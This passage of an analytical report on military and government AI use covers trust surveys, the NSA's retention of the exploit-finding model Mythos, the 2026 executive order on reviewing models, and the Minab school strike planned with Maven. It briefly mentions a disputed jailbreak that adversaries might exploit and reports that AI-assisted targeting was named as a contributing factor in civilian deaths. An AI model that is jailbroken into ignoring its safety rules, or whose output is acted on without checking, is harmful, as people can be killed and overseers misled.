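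Younger personnel seem to combine enthusiasm and caution in much the same way. Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow studied cadets in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024). Kahn and colleagues summarize that line of work as finding that military samples trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about how to use and oversee it, and the cadets in their own study fit this description.

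Willingness to use a technology can depend as much on the circumstances as on general attitudes toward it. Lushenko cites a 2019 finding by Macdonald and Schneider that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. An analyst might similarly welcome a model's help with a routine weekly summary but refuse it for a warning that could start an evacuation. A survey of general trust in AI would not capture this difference.

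Lushenko also mentions research on trust by proxy, in which people decide whether to trust a machine by watching how others treat it. This probably has a strong effect in the military, where people take cues from their commanders. Opinions collected after Hegseth told the entire workforce to start using GenAI.mil should be treated with caution, because some people who say they trust the portal may be repeating what their boss thinks.

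### People who use AI most

AI company employees face far fewer barriers to using AI than people working on classified networks, and their views can be compared with the public's. In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but disagreed about what would come next.

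Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with only 5% of American workers. The average staff member expected AI to be able to do 75% of their job, and the average worker expected 28%.

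This challenges the idea that people without intensive experience misjudge present AI. If the public already has roughly the right picture, an analyst could get by on news reports and a personal account. But many Americans had used a model by August 2026, so the American public at that time isn't a good stand-in for people who have never used one. Two groups can also agree about what AI can do and still disagree about how useful it is.

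There is some sign of that in the survey itself. Among Americans who used AI at work, 26% said it cut some task to a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Sacher and colleagues asked about tasks that suit AI well, so the gap isn't only because Anthropic's staff have more suitable work, though programming may suit AI better than even the most suitable tasks in most jobs. Staff may also have better tools and more practice, like the Pentagon official who got far more done at home than at the office.

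When the researchers put people's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median forecast for American economic growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to that gap. The two groups reasoned about unemployment in nearly the same way. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more people to lose jobs. The researchers conclude that the groups differ more in their experience of AI than in how they think the labor market works.

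Experience is a plausible explanation, but the survey can't rule out others. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic. Once there, they hear about unreleased models and work for a company that benefits when others share their optimism. A survey of the same people before and after they joined would be more informative.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that 73% of AI experts were positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. The experts expected generative AI to assist with 80% of work hours in the United States by 2030, while the public expected 10%. But both groups expected AI to harm elections and personal relationships.

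Together, the cadet results and these polls suggest that familiarity with AI doesn't push opinion in one direction. Cadets knew more about AI than civilians and were more doubtful that it was more accurate than humans, while AI experts know more than the public and expect it to spread much faster. Both groups could be right, since a person can expect a technology to improve quickly and still check its work today.

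For officials who plan against foreign AI, the forecasts may matter more than opinions about present models. If hands-on use mainly changes what people expect from AI in four years, an agency that asks its staff only about what current models can do could get the same answers from users and non-users, and wrongly conclude that users had learned nothing from access.

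## Case reports from the NSA, the White House and the Iran war

None of the surveys or experiments followed officials making a real decision, but in 2026 journalists reported three episodes in which contact with a model supposedly affected such a decision. The NSA kept testing Anthropic's Mythos after the Pentagon banned the company's products. The White House gave up its hands-off policy on new models, reportedly in part out of alarm at Mythos. American forces bombed an Iranian school after using AI to help plan their strikes.

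Cases like these become public because something unusual happened. Reporters are unlikely to hear about an agency that tries a model for a month without anyone changing their mind, so a few published cases can show that hands-on use sometimes affects decisions, but not how often. Even then, the decision-makers must have used the model themselves or relied on someone who had.

### The NSA keeps Mythos

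By mid-April, less than two months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the company had a new model, Mythos Preview, that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic thought it too dangerous to release widely, so it gave access to about 40 organizations and named only 12 of them. On April 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was among the unnamed organizations. Two sources said the agency was using the model, and one said its use was also spreading elsewhere in the department. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

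Firmer evidence came in August, in a New York Times story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Officials told the Times that the NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. Its staff were looking for weaknesses in the networks of the U.S. military, China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The Pentagon still didn't allow anyone to use Claude for intelligence analysis or writing code. In the same story, a Pentagon official said the order to purge Anthropic's products from the department was absolute.

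Senior NSA officials had argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos. A senior official who had recently left the government said giving up Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

The NSA's testers used the model directly, but nobody has reported how many there were. The senior officials may have tried it themselves, but more likely they relied on their staff's findings. There is no sign that Hegseth or Michael used it. The case suggests that a small group of testers can influence superiors who have never used the model.

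Testers can probably show superiors what a model can do more easily with software flaws than with most intelligence work. If Mythos reports a way into a network, an engineer can test it, so a skeptical superior doesn't have to trust anyone's impression of the model. No one can check a draft assessment of a foreign leader's intentions that way. But the NSA hasn't published how many flaws Mythos found, or how other models did on the same networks. OpenAI was also offering security researchers a specialized model, GPT 5.5 Cyber, so it is hard to say how much the NSA would have lost without Mythos.

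The NSA may have kept Mythos for other reasons. The military was still within its six months for phasing out Anthropic's products, so using one in April didn't clearly break the ban, although a phase-out wouldn't normally include taking up a new product. Breaking into foreign networks is also part of the NSA's job, and any agency would try hard to keep a promising tool for that. According to Axios, some people in the administration wanted the dispute to end so they could use what Anthropic was building.

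The model's reputation may also have mattered as much as anyone's experience with it. Once Anthropic announced Mythos, the Pentagon realized it had barred itself from a potentially very powerful cyberweapon, and a former official recalled that "panic set in". Most of the people who panicked can't have tried the model, since so few had access. Reputation could easily explain why the NSA wanted Mythos in April, but it explains less well why the agency was still defending it months later. By then its own staff had results to show, so testing probably helped preserve the exception.

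### From hands-off to government review

In its first year, the second Trump administration largely left AI developers alone, as David Sacks, the venture capitalist who ran its AI policy, had advised. Sacks left the post early in 2026. The policy then changed several times in about three months, and press accounts often conflate the changes.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
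| May 21 | Trump declines to sign a draft order with a 90-day government review | AI companies' new models |
| June 2 | Trump signs a weaker order with voluntary early access | Models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department cuts off foreign nationals | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Late June | The administration lifts the cut-off | The same two models |
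| August | Officials tell leading developers that the government will review new models | New models, except open ones |

Trump rejected the May draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer says the draft required companies to submit their models. The objection was that a 90-day wait would help Chinese competitors.

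#### What the June order provides

The order Trump did sign is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called it the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release. It gave several agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up a scheme that works roughly like this:

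1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests for the hacking ability of AI models and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
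4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly states that it is not a licensing requirement. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that handed over a model only a day before releasing it to its partners would still be taking part.

Under the order, the early-access period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, which can be much earlier than its release to the public. Had the scheme existed when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations, the government could have had the model up to 30 days before they did, even though it wasn't being released to the public. Some summaries describe the early access differently. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* refers to review before models go to the public.

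The scheme gives officials, though probably only a few, hands-on use of models that almost nobody else has. The order doesn't specify who would get accounts or where the model would run, and it doesn't put a model on SIPRNet for ordinary analysts. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

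#### The cut-off and the August review

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos but meant for general use. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, quotes the letter, which also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Philadelphia Inquirer's story mentions only Mythos and only foreigners, but Anthropic suspended every customer to be sure of complying. Neither RUSI nor the Times reported whether the NSA also lost access.

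About two weeks later the administration lifted the ban without a public explanation. In August it called in executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers. Officials told them the government would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to make biological weapons, or to break into classified American systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. Open models, including many Chinese ones, were exempt. One executive said the exemption made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous.

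The only evidence for the August review is one newspaper story, and it's unclear how the review relates to the June order. The 60-day period had just ended, so officials may only have been presenting the voluntary scheme. But the executives apparently heard that the government *would* review their models, and the June order's tests cover hacking but not biology.

#### How much of this was Mythos

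Officials and others told the Times that Mythos had "spooked" people inside the administration. That is plausible, but the timing supports it only loosely. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed Mythos with Amodei on April 17, when the NSA was already using the model. A month later, Trump still turned down the stricter order because the argument about China outweighed any alarm in April and May.

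The June cut-off had a more immediate possible cause. RUSI reports that the government and Anthropic disagreed about a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules) that adversaries might exploit. Such a flaw matters far more once a model is on general sale, and Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Hostility toward the company may also have contributed. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, complained that the first use of export controls on AI was "to blast an American company". After a meeting at the G7 summit, Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, and the White House and the company were reportedly working on a way to judge how severe such flaws are. The ban may have ended because the two sides had started to settle their dispute over the jailbreak.

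Mythos is an even weaker explanation for the biological part of the August review. By then, news outlets had reported on a virus designed with AI and on AI agents breaking into outside companies' networks.

No account describes Trump, Lutnick or Sacks using Mythos. Wiles and Bessent may have known it mainly through Amodei, who had good reason to stress how powerful it was. The NSA's testers had used it themselves, but whether or how their findings reached the White House isn't public. The best sign that they had some influence is the June order, which makes the government's treatment of a model depend on tests and leaves the decision to the head of the NSA. However, the NSA might have been given that role anyway, because it is the obvious agency to judge hacking tools.

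Even if testing did influence the policy, the officials who changed it may have learned rather little about AI. RUSI cautions that a model's benchmark performance is not the same as its value in a real operation. A White House aide who reads that a model passed a classified threshold has learned one important fact about it, but only secondhand, as in a briefing.

### The strike on the school in Minab

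On February 28, the first day of the U.S.-Israeli war on Iran, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The attack killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths.

#### How the school became a target

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, with an agency responsible for keeping each entry current. The school had once been part of the naval base next door. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated the two by 2016, and that the school had gained its own entrances, a sports field and blue and pink walls. The DIA's data still labeled the building a military target, and officers at Central Command used that data to create the missile's coordinates. Intelligence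 officers are expected to check old DIA data against newer satellite images, and the preliminary inquiry hadn't established why nobody did so.

Planners used AI through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Claude had a narrower role within Maven, scanning and summarizing documents, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but it probably attributed the whole system's output to Claude.

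Central Command's officers and analysts used Maven directly. A three-star commander usually approves such strikes, and whoever approved this one may have seen only the finished recommendation. Nobody has reported whether anyone asked a language model about this building, so the link between the strike and frontier models is weaker than the headlines suggest.

#### Changing explanations

In March, officials told the New York Times that investigators had looked at AI and that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. They blamed ordinary human error. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search would have turned up the school.

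By July, the reports were about warnings missed before the Minab school strike. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen and the computer systems didn't communicate with each other.

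In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Pentagon investigators had also named reliance on AI-assisted targeting as a contributing factor. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

These explanations are compatible. The mistake began with an old database entry, and Maven may have made it easier to act on the entry without checking it. But the claim about AI rests on secondhand accounts of an unpublished review, and "reliance" could mean anything from an officer trusting Maven's ranking over a warning to the strike merely going through Maven, as a great many did.

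Everyone involved also has a reason to prefer one account of what happened. Palantir sells the software. Officers might want some of the blame to fall on the software, while Pentagon leaders who had just announced an "AI-first" strategy would not want AI to be blamed.

Investigators would need to show that someone trusted Maven over the bypassed warnings before calling this automation bias. An officer working from a printed list could have ignored those warnings just as easily. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA relied on outdated maps and supplied the wrong target. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

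The planners may even have used too little AI. Albergotti reports that reviewers who noticed something odd about a target could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It isn't known whether anyone asked for this for the Minab target.

#### Whether speed was to blame

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target, so "mistakes will be made". American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Albergotti, reviewers would have looked at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strikes. One reviewer checking 1,000 targets in 48 hours would have less than three minutes for each. With 50 reviewers on duty around the clock, each target could get nearly two and a half hours of review, which should be plenty of time to notice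 features such as a playground.

Nobody has published the number of reviewers. The Washington Post reported that planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and that older targets may not have had a fresh review. That supports Feldstein's worry, but a commander who wanted 1,000 strikes on the first day could have overloaded the reviewers without any AI.

#### The unpublished findings

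The military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school, a U.S. official told the Associated Press (2026), but four months later the Pentagon had released no findings. Members of Congress demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relays a Bloomberg story that Pentagon officials intended in October to hold the report back until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on November 3, and the findings were still unpublished on November 26.

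Within three weeks of the strike, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress had written to Hegseth to ask about the use of AI in Iran. They were right to ask, but few of them can have seen Maven in use.

The findings, when they come, may settle what happened at Minab, but they won't show how often officers who use Maven make such mistakes, or whether they make more than officers without it. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military can't tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse if it doesn't assess the effects of the operations that use them. Within a month, 13,000 targets had been struck. For each one, Central Command could record whether Maven had suggested it, whether anyone had checked it against recent images, and what the weapon hit.
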